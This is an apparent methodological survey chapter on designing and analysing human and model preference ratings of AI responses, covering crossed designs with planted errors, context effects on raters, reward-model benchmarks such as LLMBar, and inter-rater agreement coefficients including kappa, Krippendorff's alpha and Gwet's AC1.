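Researchers sometimes defend a set of criteria by showing that it predicts people's overall choices. Huo and colleagues report a particularly strong result of this kind. Three native Japanese listeners judged most of their comparisons. Each listener first chose the better recording overall, with no ties allowed, and then compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts, with ties allowed. For each dimension, the researchers subtracted the votes for recording B from the votes for recording A and divided by the number of listeners. The unweighted sum of the five results predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 comparisons, and in 82.6% of 293 comparisons of Spanish recordings, where listeners agreed less.

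Two explanations would each predict a figure like 93%. The listeners may have heard differences on the five dimensions and based their overall choice on them, in which case the criteria are a sound decomposition of the preference. Or, because they had already chosen a winner when they reached the dimensions, they may have marked that recording up to match. The instructions told them that a recording could win overall and lose on a dimension, which should have reduced this effect but may not have eliminated it. Huo and colleagues warn that the result does not prove that the sum causes the overall choice, or that the five dimensions are exhaustive.

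A model that could weight each dimension differently did no better than the equal sum, at 92.1%. This could be because all five dimensions mattered about equally to listeners or, just as plausibly, because all five were noisy copies of one impression, so the weights don't settle the question either.

Listeners chose a tie in 55.1% of their judgements on the dimensions. This is the best evidence against a complete halo, because it shows that they did not favour the winner on every dimension. A weaker halo is still possible, because with so many ties, one or two marks for the winner are enough to make the sum favour it.

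The comparisons that divided the listeners suggest the opposite. The overall vote was two to one in 122 of the 302 comparisons. The summed dimension scores matched the majority in 93.0% of the 302, or 281, so they must have matched it in at least 101 of the 122 split votes (83%), even if they did so in every unanimous one. With votes that close, three other listeners might well have chosen the other recording. The frequent match with this particular majority suggests that the scores reflect something about these listeners as well as the recordings, perhaps a halo effect or perhaps what these listeners really heard.

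Collecting the two kinds of judgement from different people would help distinguish these explanations. One panel would choose the better recording, and a second would judge only the dimensions. A third panel would also choose the better recording, to show how well a new group of listeners can predict the first panel's choices. If the dimension votes predicted those choices about as well as the third panel did, the criteria would explain much of the 93%. If they did much worse, a good part of the 93% probably came from having the same people answer both questions.

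## Changing the instruction while the response stays the same

Asking raters about quality and adherence in separate questions works only if they can judge the two separately. Researchers can instead vary the responses and the instruction and collect a single overall score. In a crossed design, every strategy appears with every level of quality, so a difference in quality can't be mistaken for an effect of strategy.

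### Two strategies, with and without an error

Suppose a researcher prepares four responses to the paracetamol question. An authoritative one and a cautious one give the correct maximum of 4 grams, and a copy of each gives 6 grams. The researcher does the same for many other medical questions, planting one error in each copy. Raters see no instruction and score each response from 1 to 5. These are invented averages:

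| | No error | Error | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Cautious | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Advantage of authoritative | 0.8 | 1.2 | |

The quality effect is the average drop in rating from an error, (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6 points. The strategy effect is the average advantage of the authoritative responses, (0.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.0 point.

The authoritative responses average 4.0 and the cautious ones 3.0, the same one-point gap as in the earlier example, where it could have come from quality, taste or both. In this case, half of the responses in each set contain the same errors. If the two versions are also equally complete and clear, ΔQ is 0 and the strategy effect accounts for the full one-point gap.

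If the model had determined which responses contained errors, the gap could have been very different even with the same rater tastes. With errors in every authoritative response and no cautious one, the gap would be 3.8 − 3.4 = 0.4 points. With errors in every cautious response and no authoritative one, it would be 4.2 − 2.6 = 1.6 points.

The table also shows that an error lowers the rating by 0.4 points less in an authoritative response than in a cautious one. Statisticians call this an *interaction*. The additive model has no interaction term, so it gives quality the same weight under every strategy. Because of the interaction, the strategy effect depends on how common errors are. The effect is 1.0 points when half of the responses contain an error, but for a model that makes such an error 5% of the time under either strategy, it is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.82 points.

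Raters may overlook errors in confident text, as crowdworkers seem to have done with the hidden preambles. They may also notice the errors and forgive them, or the scale may leave too little room at the top to show how much better the correct authoritative response is. Researchers could test the first explanation by asking raters, after they score a response, whether they noticed anything false.

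Interactions take more data to estimate than main effects. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each of the four cells has 100 independent ratings, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 points for the strategy effect and 0.4 for the interaction. A study of that size would measure the one-point strategy effect well but could easily miss the interaction. Halving the interaction's margin of error would take four times as many ratings.

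### Showing raters the instruction

The researcher now shows an instruction above each error-free response. The cautious response scores 4.3 under an instruction to be cautious and 2.9 under one to be authoritative. This difference of 1.4 points, called the adherence contrast, can't be explained by the response's accuracy or manner, because the response is the same in both cases.

Part of the 1.4 might still come from the instruction itself. People may score every response a little higher when they read a sensible request for caution. Testing the authoritative response under both instructions shows how large this part is:

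| Instruction shown | Cautious response | Authoritative response |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Be authoritative | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Following the instruction raises the cautious response's rating by 1.4 points and the authoritative response's by 1.2. If adherence adds b points and the request for caution adds g points to either response, then b + g = 1.4 and b − g = 1.2. Adherence therefore adds 1.3 points, and the wording of the request for caution adds 0.1 to either response.

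The authoritative response still averages higher in this table, at 4.0 against 3.6 for the cautious one, but this 0.4-point gap is half the 0.8-point gap between the same two responses when raters saw no instruction. In this example, raters who know what the model was supposed to do rely less on their own taste, so a strategy effect measured with the instruction hidden may not apply to raters who can see it.

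Combining the instructions with the planted errors would show how people weigh accuracy against following instructions. When the instruction asks for caution, the correct authoritative response scores 3.4. If an error lowers the cautious response's score by 0.8 points, as it did before, the cautious response with the dangerous dose would score 3.5, slightly higher than the correct authoritative response.

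An instruction to be cautious may also tell raters something about the users, for example that many of them are ill. Raters may then prefer the cautious response because they think it serves those users better, not because it follows the instruction. A further condition could test this by describing the users without asking for caution. If the description raised the cautious response's ratings as much as the instruction did, following the instruction would explain little of the increase.

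### Planting errors and checking the manipulation

The design works only if the two versions differ as intended. Hedging is a particular problem when the cautious instruction softens the error itself, because "the maximum may be around 6 grams" is less wrong than "the maximum is 6 grams". The researcher should state the dose in the same words in both versions and put the hedges elsewhere.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used a crossed design with planted errors. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, combining two lengths (about 100 or 50 words) with six kinds of answer: correct, three degrees of factual error, and two degrees of faulty English. For a question about stress, the serious errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. GPT-4 sometimes left out an error it had been instructed to include, so Wu and Aji reviewed every answer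 and edited those that did not meet the requirements. Without this check, some answers labeled wrong would have been correct, and the study would have understated how much errors matter.

Raters compared every pair of versions in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 crowdworkers judged them all, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Four of the 12 versions form a table like the invented one:

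| | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Cost of the errors | 66 | 33 | 270 | 197 |

Major errors lowered crowdworkers' ratings by 50 points on average and brevity lowered them by 105, while for experts the drops were 234 and 97. The crowdworkers therefore rated a long answer full of major errors above a short correct one, and the experts did the opposite. The common summary of this study, that people prefer fluent falsehoods to short truths, does not hold for the experts when the errors are major.

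The expert figures are rough, because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the sampled comparisons. Length is also an imperfect measure of manner, since a longer answer can contain more useful detail. Still, the two groups differ enough to suggest that the size of a quality effect depends heavily on who is rating.

Researchers who vary tone need a similar check, such as having a separate group judge how cautious each version seems. Those who vary the instruction also need to know that raters read it. If the adherence contrast is zero, raters may not care about the instruction or may never have looked at it. Asking them at the end what the instruction was would distinguish the two.

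Randomisation deals with differences between raters and between questions. Each rater should see only one version of each response, chosen at random, because somebody who sees the same text under two instructions will guess the purpose of the study. Over many questions, each rater can still see every condition equally often, so that lenient raters aren't concentrated in one condition. Pairwise studies should also randomise the order of the answers, since Wu and Aji's experts tended to favour the second one.

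### Giving raters more context

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, gave some raters information about the user that the models did not have. For example, two models answer "Is coffee good for you?" knowing only the question. Some raters see just the question and the answers, while others also see that the user was asked about high blood pressure and said yes. An answer that lists the benefits of antioxidants may look good to the first group and careless to the second.

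Language models generated the follow-up questions and possible replies. When 251 people checked a sample, they considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of replies realistic. For the main experiment, the researchers randomised the order of the answers and randomly assigned each rater to one of three conditions: no context, context for the rater only, or context for both the rater and the models. In each condition, three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three pairs of models, giving 2,700 ratings in total.

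With context, agreement between human raters rose by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Explanations based on surface properties such as style became 5 to 7 points less common across the study's human and model judges. Context could also reverse which of two models came out ahead. This fits the idea that raters judge how a response is written when they don't know what it is supposed to achieve.

However, before choosing, raters with context also filled in a checklist marking whether each answer satisfied each of the user's stated needs. This ensured that they read the context, but it also gave them specific things to look for, which could reduce their attention to style even without the context. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the context and the checklist. A group that read the context without filling in the checklist would have shown how much each contributed.

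### Instructions that reverse a preference

Pitis and colleagues describe mathematically what happens when a judge lacks context. In their *intent–utility model*, a user has an intent i, meaning everything they want from the response. The user's prompt x expresses only part of that intent. A response y has a utility u(i, y) that depends on the intent. A judge has to infer the intent from the prompt, then chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with u(i, y) in place of the reward r(x, y).

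Extra context, such as a system prompt, narrows the possible intents. The value of a response given the prompt alone is its average value across the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each is.

In the table of instructions, the cautious response is 0.9 points better when the instruction asks for caution and 1.7 points worse when it asks for authority. If both instructions are equally likely, these differences partly cancel, and the cautious response is only 0.4 points worse on average. A judge who doesn't know the instruction should therefore be almost indifferent between the two responses, even though an informed judge would clearly prefer one of them.

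Pitis and colleagues use the model to divide a judge's error into two parts. Let Δ<sub>c</sub> be the true difference in value between two responses in the actual context c. A hat marks the judge's estimate, and ĉ is the context that the judge assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the *prediction error*, or how far off the judge would be if it knew the context. The second is the *inference error*, or how much the judge's estimate changes because it assumed the wrong context.

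Suppose the instruction asks for caution, so the true difference is 0.9 in favour of the cautious response. A reward model given this instruction estimates 0.7. Without it, the model scores the responses as if the developer wanted authority and estimates −1.5. The prediction error is 0.2, the inference error is 2.2, and the total error is 2.4. Better training on preferences could remove at most the 0.2, and removing the other 2.2 requires supplying the instruction.

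More detailed context makes preferences easier to predict but is harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context could name the preferred response, which would make prediction trivial but inferring the context as hard as writing the response. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth. Their results offer some support, since the models they tested predicted preferences better from a specific criterion than from a description of the user's situation.

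One prompt in the dataset of reversed preferences that the researchers built to test reward models asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if the criterion is discussion of the food industry. A judge that ignores the criterion should be right about half the time, however well it recognises good writing.

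GPT-4 Turbo generated the prompts' criteria, situations and responses, then rejected examples that failed a list of requirements, including that both responses be of high quality. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The table gives the accuracy of two models on the test pairs, and on a second dataset whose contexts are system prompts:

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo, no context | GPT-4 Turbo, with context | Model trained on the pairs, with context |
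|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion stated | 50.2% | 90.1% | 98.5% |
| Situation described | 50.0% | 74.8% | 96.2% |
| System prompts | 50.1% | 64.0% | 78.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to hidden instructions. Even when shown the system prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose the response written for that prompt less than two-thirds of the time. The researchers note that this dataset was not designed around reversals, which may explain the lower figures. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

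Another test asked models to give poor responses higher ratings. A judge that followed this instruction should have disagreed with the original human or model preferences. The smaller instruction-tuned Llama 3 model still agreed with them 86.5% of the time on one dataset, while GPT-4 Turbo agreed 30.9% of the time. A model can therefore continue to score general quality even when instructed to use a different criterion.

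In a small human validation, the researchers judged 100 randomly chosen examples of each type without seeing the labels, with responses and contexts in random order. They agreed with the labels on 97% of the examples with stated criteria (95% confidence interval 93.7% to 100%) and 95% of those with described situations (90.7% to 99.3%). This confirms that an attentive person who knows the purpose of the dataset can usually see which response fits, but it doesn't show whether ordinary raters would make the same choices.

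The examples are also easier than real cases. Pitis and colleagues filtered out ambiguous ones, and the rest are all single exchanges, mostly in English. Both responses in a pair are supposed to be good, so the pairs don't show what people do when the response that fits the instruction is the worse one.

### Responses that only look better

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a test around that conflict in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Each of the 419 pairs in their dataset, LLMBar, contains one response that follows the instruction and one that does not. In most pairs, the response that does not follow the instruction is more polished.

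The largest group of adversarial pairs, 134 of 319, comes from swapping instructions. The researchers took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same collection. A weak model answered the first, while the second already had an answer from a stronger model or a person. They presented both answers as responses to the first instruction. The second answer tends to read better, but it was written for the other instruction.

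To make the adversarial set hard, the researchers ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked and edited the remaining pairs by hand. The other 100 pairs, the natural set, came from existing preference data. For this set, they corrected or discarded pairs in which neither response was objectively better.

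For the human check, two of the researchers, neither of whom had helped assemble the dataset, independently chose the response that better followed the instruction in each of 80 sampled pairs. They agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with agreement of 66% and 63% in two earlier datasets of general preferences.

Agreement was probably higher because the judges answered a narrower question, they were experts, and the researchers had removed pairs without a clear answer. The 90% on natural pairs comes from only 20 examples, so the 95% interval is about 70% to 97%. The check shows that careful people can recognise which response follows the instruction, even when the other looks better. Zeng and colleagues did not ask crowdworkers for an overall preference on these pairs, so the check does not show how often raters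 would choose the more polished response in ordinary rating work.

Reward models from 2023 did badly. One trained on human preferences picked the response that followed the instruction in 70.0% of natural pairs but only 38.0% of adversarial ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its training data had apparently led it to score polish above adherence to the instruction. The filter may partly explain the low figure, because it kept the pairs that ChatGPT judged wrongly, and other automatic judges are likely to make the same mistakes.

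The wording of the judge's instructions also affected its score. GPT-4 scored 73.1% on the adversarial set with a plain request to choose the better response, and 80.8% when the prompt also included rules such as prioritizing whether the response honestly carries out the instruction. The best combination of prompts reached 82.8%. Researchers still use LLMBar to test automatic judges, as in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026).

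LLMBar covers only two combinations of polish and instruction-following, pairing a plain response that follows the instruction with a polished one that does not. A judge's accuracy therefore shows which factor matters more to the judge, but not how much each matters. The swapped pairs could support a fuller test because the polished response answers a different instruction. If people saw the same two responses under that instruction, their choice should reverse. The size of the shift in preference would measure how much they value instruction-following, and any preference that stayed the same under both instructions would reflect polish and general quality.

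### One judge who knows the criterion and one who does not

A researcher can also leave the instruction unchanged and show it to only one of two judges scoring the same response. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to choose training pairs in which the reason for each preference is clearer.

Their method begins with a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes questions for which the criterion might matter, and various models produce 20 responses to each question. Two judges each score every response three times from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep each judge's middle score. The first judge sees the criterion and scores how well the response satisfies it. The second, the blind judge, sees only the question and the response and scores overall quality.

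The first check asks whether the criterion matters for a given question. Responses that score above 7 from the first judge form one group and those below 7 another. The researchers then compare the blind judge's scores for the two groups, using an effect size called *Cohen's d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean blind score, criterion met} - \text{mean blind score, criterion not met}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

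If the means are 8 and 7 and the standard deviation within the groups is 1, d is 1. The researchers keep questions with a d between 0.5 and 2.0. Below that range, meeting the criterion makes little difference to quality, as when a piece of creative writing is required to cite legal sources. Above it, the difference may be too obvious to teach a model much, as when a response is in the wrong language. A very high d can also result from coarse scores. If one group has three scores of 7 and the other has three scores of 6, there is no variation within the groups, so d is infinite even though the responses differ by one point.

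Using the blind judge's scores avoids circularity. The first judge's scores define the groups, so those scores would differ between the groups even if the criterion were unrelated to quality.

The second check looks at individual pairs. Let Δ<sub>A</sub> be the gap between two responses on the criterion and Δ<sub>B</sub> the gap in the blind judge's scores. The *attribution ratio* is

$$AR = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

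with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The researchers discard pairs with a ratio below 0.6.

In one medical example, a 60-year-old woman with high triglycerides, a type of blood fat, needs a drug that does not increase the risk of muscle damage. The criterion requires the response to identify omega-3 fatty acids. One response does, and scores 9 on the criterion and 8 from the blind judge. The other confidently recommends fenofibrate, which does carry the risk, and scores 1 on the criterion and 6 from the blind judge. The gaps are 8 on the criterion and 2 from the blind judge, so the ratio is 8 / 8 = 1.0 and the pair stays. If the gaps had been 2 and 4, the ratio would have been 0.5 and the pair would have been removed.

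The blind judge, which was not given the criterion, scored the fenofibrate response 6, meaning partially useful, although the response names the wrong drug. It gave substantial credit to a fluent medical error, a weakness that people also show when errors are planted in responses.

A ratio of 1.0 means only that the gap on the criterion was at least as large as the blind gap. It does not mean that the criterion caused the whole difference in quality, because the blind judge might have taken off its two points for length and the ratio would be the same. Wang and colleagues therefore use the ratio to rank pairs and do not treat it as a percentage.

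The selection rules also make the method unsuitable, as it stands, for measuring a strategy effect. The researchers keep a pair only if the response that better meets the criterion also has the higher blind score. If the criterion were "be cautious" and the blind judge tended to score cautious responses lower, the rules would remove the pairs that showed this tendency, which a study of strategy would have to keep.

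For training, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training data contained the pairs but not the criteria. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Benchmark | Before training | 35,000 human-labelled pairs | Two-judge method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
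| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 41.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| PLawBench (Chinese law) | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 |

The method used 20,000 pairs for the three general benchmarks, 2,000 for medicine and 6,000 for law. The 35,000 human-labelled pairs come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. The general criteria were extracted from those pairs, so the synthetic data still depended on human judgement, even though the comparison appears to favour synthetic data.

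A better test of the two judges keeps the pool of responses the same and changes how the researchers select pairs. On IFBench, random pairs scored 29.7, compared with 31.0 for the criterion judge alone, 31.7 for the blind judge alone and 35.0 for both together. On PLawBench, the corresponding scores were 33.4, 44.1, 42.5 and 47.9. Using both judges gave the highest score on each benchmark, but the margins on IFBench are small. Its scores move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 prompts, so using both judges beat using the blind judge alone by about ten prompts.

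Wang and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so they can't separate such differences from random variation between runs. Both judges were the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different prompts. If that model is biased toward long answers, it may reward length both with and without the criterion, and comparing its two scores would not expose the bias. When three other models replaced the blind judge on 50 pairs, their ratios correlated with the originals at 0.83 to 0.84, but different models can share a bias toward length.

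No human raters judged the pairs. People might find it harder than a model to score a criterion without being swayed by their general impression, or they might catch medical errors that the blind judge missed. Researchers could test both possibilities by randomly assigning people to two groups that judge the same responses, one with the criterion and one without. If the responses also contained planted errors, the researchers would not need a language model to decide which responses were better.

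## How agreement between raters is computed

Studies that collect several ratings per response usually report how much the raters agreed. But two common formulas can give 0.89 and −0.05 for the same ratings, so readers need to know which formula the researchers used and what it counts as chance agreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of responses to which two raters give the same label. If two people judge whether 100 responses comply with an instruction and give the same verdict on 90, their percent agreement is 90%. Some matches would occur by chance, since two people who each said yes at random half the time would match on about 50.

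Most coefficients correct for this in the same general way:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and A<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficient is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. With 90% observed agreement and 50% expected agreement, the coefficient is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

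*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that A<sub>e</sub> comes from a model of how people would assign labels without the kind of agreement being studied, not from observation. The coefficients differ mainly in which model they use.

### Cohen's kappa and its weighted form

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort the same responses into categories. Chance here means that each rater keeps their own overall rate for each category but assigns the labels without regard to the response. If p<sub>1c</sub> and p<sub>2c</sub> are the rates at which the two raters use category c, then

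$$A_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Suppose one rater calls 80 of 100 responses compliant, the other calls 40 compliant, and they agree on 60. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / 0.56 = 0.29.

On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, the credit for scores k and l on a scale with K points is

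$$w_{kl} = 1 - \left(\frac{k-l}{K-1}\right)^2$$

On a five-point scale, two ratings that differ by one point receive an agreement weight of 0.94, with 0.75 for a difference of two, 0.44 for three and 0 for four. These weights are generous, since two people who scored at random, using all five points equally often, would average 0.75. Kappa measures only the improvement over that chance average.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students score responses from Anthropic's preference data from 1 to 5, with two students per response. The two students gave the same score 35.7% of the time and were one point apart 36.3% of the time, and the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.48. When the same students compared responses in pairs, kappa was 0.43. Leaving out cases where two students differed by three points or more raised the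 kappas to 0.70 and 0.72, and the researchers describe the remaining data as high quality. But removing the largest disagreements will raise kappa whatever the quality of the data.

Kappa can also compare one person's ratings of the same item on two occasions. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators received some questions twice. They gave the same score 82% of the time, and the weighted kappa was 0.69.

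### More raters and missing ratings

Fleiss's kappa allows any number of raters, and different people can rate different responses, as long as every response has the same number of ratings. The agreement on one response is the share of pairs of ratings that match. If two raters say yes and a third says no, one of the three pairs matches, so the agreement is 1/3. A<sub>o</sub> is the average over all responses. Chance means that everybody assigns labels at the same pooled rates p<sub>c</sub>:

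$$A_e = \sum_c p_c^2$$

Pooling changes kappa when raters say yes at different rates. In the example where one person says yes to 80 responses and the other to 40, the pooled rate is 60%, chance agreement rises to 0.52, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.17, compared with 0.29 for Cohen's kappa. Cohen's kappa measures how well the raters agree given that one is stricter, while Fleiss's kappa also penalizes the difference in strictness.

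Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D<sub>o</sub> is the average distance between two ratings of the same response, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole study. The distance is 0 or 1 for categories and usually the squared difference for numerical scores. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits crowdwork in which each person rates only some of the responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev switched to alpha when they combined four ordered labels for each pair.

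*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label categories and no labels are missing. The two are often close, but alpha pools the raters' labels, as Fleiss's kappa does. In the 80-and-40 example, alpha is also 0.17.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one category dominates. It uses the general form with a different expected agreement, which *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) writes as

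$$A_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$$

where K is the number of categories. Gwet's model assumes that people guess on only some of the responses and that their guesses fall evenly across the categories. The more evenly raters use the categories overall, the more guessing the formula infers. With two categories, expected agreement is 0.5 when the labels split evenly and falls towards zero as one label takes over. A weighted version for ordered scores, AC2, gives partial credit; *PrivDev* (2026) uses it with the quadratic weights above.

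### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. The rest comes from the rater's leniency and error (l and e in the additive model). The ICC has no separate term for chance. It is zero when two ratings of the same response are no more alike than ratings of different responses.

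Suppose differences between responses contribute a variance of 0.6, rater leniency 0.2 and error 0.2. If leniency counts as disagreement, the ICC for a single rater is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.60. If the researcher only cares whether raters score responses consistently relative to one another, leniency is excluded and the ICC is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The average of five raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's score, with an ICC of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 0.88 when leniency counts as disagreement. All three values describe the same ratings, so readers can't tell which one a paper reports unless it names the form.

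| Coefficient | Raters | Ratings | Missing ratings allowed? | What chance means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories | No | Labels assigned at random, at each rater's own rates |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered scores | No | The same, with partial credit |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more | Categories | No | Labels assigned at random, at pooled rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories or scores | Yes | Ratings shuffled across responses |
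| AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Categories (AC1), ordered scores (AC2) | Yes, in their general form | Guesses on some responses, spread evenly over categories |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores | Depends on the form | Ratings of one response no more alike than ratings of different ones |

### When nearly every response complies

Two raters judge whether each response in two samples of 100 complies with its instruction. Nearly all the responses comply in the first sample, and about half do in the second. The raters disagree on ten responses in each sample.

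| | Skewed sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 45 |
| Both say no | 0 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement under Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | 0.500 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **−0.05** | **0.80** |
| Chance agreement under AC1 | 0.095 | 0.500 |
| **AC1** | **0.89** | **0.80** |

In the skewed sample, each rater says yes 95 times. Two people who each rejected five responses at random would match 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The raters matched slightly less often, 90% of the time, so kappa is just below zero. Under AC1, expected agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the raters' agreement is far above chance. Statisticians call the drop in kappa the *prevalence problem* or the kappa paradox. Fleiss's kappa and alpha drop in the same way.

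*LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) attributes the problem to kappa's denominator, 1 − A<sub>e</sub>, which shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. Here the denominator is only 0.095, so small changes in the ratings have large effects on kappa. If both raters had rejected just two of the 90 responses they both accepted, agreement would still be 90% and AC1 would still be 0.89, but kappa would rise to 0.23.

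Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every response the same label and the other does not, because observed and expected agreement are equal. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports values of 0.000 for this reason. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and all 14 for another, and the paper gives a kappa of 0.00 for both. If both raters used the same label for all 14, the second value should be undefined, since the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) marks such a case as undefined and reports percent agreement and AC1 instead.

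### The case for and against AC1

The argument for AC1 is that the mix of responses raters are given should not make them look worse. Suppose two raters each judge about 95% of both compliant and non-compliant responses correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90% of responses in any sample. Their kappa is 0.80 if half of the responses comply but only 0.43 if 95% do, even though their judgement is the same. For the same two samples, AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.88.

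AC1 is also steadier in small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which more than two raters gave yes/no labels, and AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same labels. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, Fleiss's kappa was −0.07 and AC1 was 0.85. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two people coded 1,482 posts for ten themes, some of them rare. They agreed 94.9% of the time on average, with an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of about 0.51. Both papers treat AC1 as the better measure of agreement.

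The argument against AC1 is that it can be high even when raters share no judgement about individual responses. Two people who never read the responses and each rejected 5% of them at random would have an expected AC1 of about 0.90, slightly above the 0.89 in the skewed example. An AC1 of 0.85 on skewed labels therefore does not by itself establish the "genuine agreement" that *Is this Citation on Point?* infers from it. The same caution applies to the AC1 of 0.94 that Hosking and colleagues reported for refusals. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance without repairing kappa.

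In the skewed example, the low kappa reflects a real problem. When 95% of responses comply, the two hypothetical raters who are right 95% of the time would both reject about five of 100 responses. The raters in the example never rejected the same response. That matters if the study is meant to find responses that break their instructions, and an AC1 of 0.89 does not show it.

Reporting agreement separately for each label avoids much of the dispute. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items to which both raters gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. In the skewed example, agreement is 180 / 190 = 95% on yes and 0 / 10 = 0% on no, while in the balanced example it is 90% on both. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* reports this figure for the presence of each theme, alongside the coefficients.

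### Low coefficients in three studies

Researchers often attribute a low coefficient to skewed ratings. Sometimes that is the whole explanation and sometimes it is only part of it.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 16 language models follow the behaviour guidelines that AI companies publish. As a check, three people judged whether 60 responses complied. Cohen's kappa was low, which the researchers attributed to most of the responses complying. In the main audit, which used language models as judges, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models complied with their own companies' guidelines about 80% of the time. At that rate, chance agreement is 0.68, and two raters who agreed on 90% of responses would still have a kappa of 0.69. So either a larger share of the 60 responses complied, or the raters must have disagreed fairly often.

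Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied a system that answers questions from the Danish national encyclopedia. Three annotators scored 100 responses from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

| Criterion | Mean score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the retrieved sources | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Relevance of the answer | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Quality of the retrieved documents | 4.21 | 0.60 |

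Hussain and Nielbo attribute the alpha of 0.01 to a ceiling effect. Almost every response scored near 5 for faithfulness, so the scores varied little. Their further claim, that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if nearly every response had the same score, is too strong. If all three annotators gave one response a 3 and the other 99 a 5, alpha would be 1. An alpha of 0.01 means that when annotators did take points off, they took them off different responses. The ceiling makes those disagreements small, but it also makes alpha very sensitive to a few of them.

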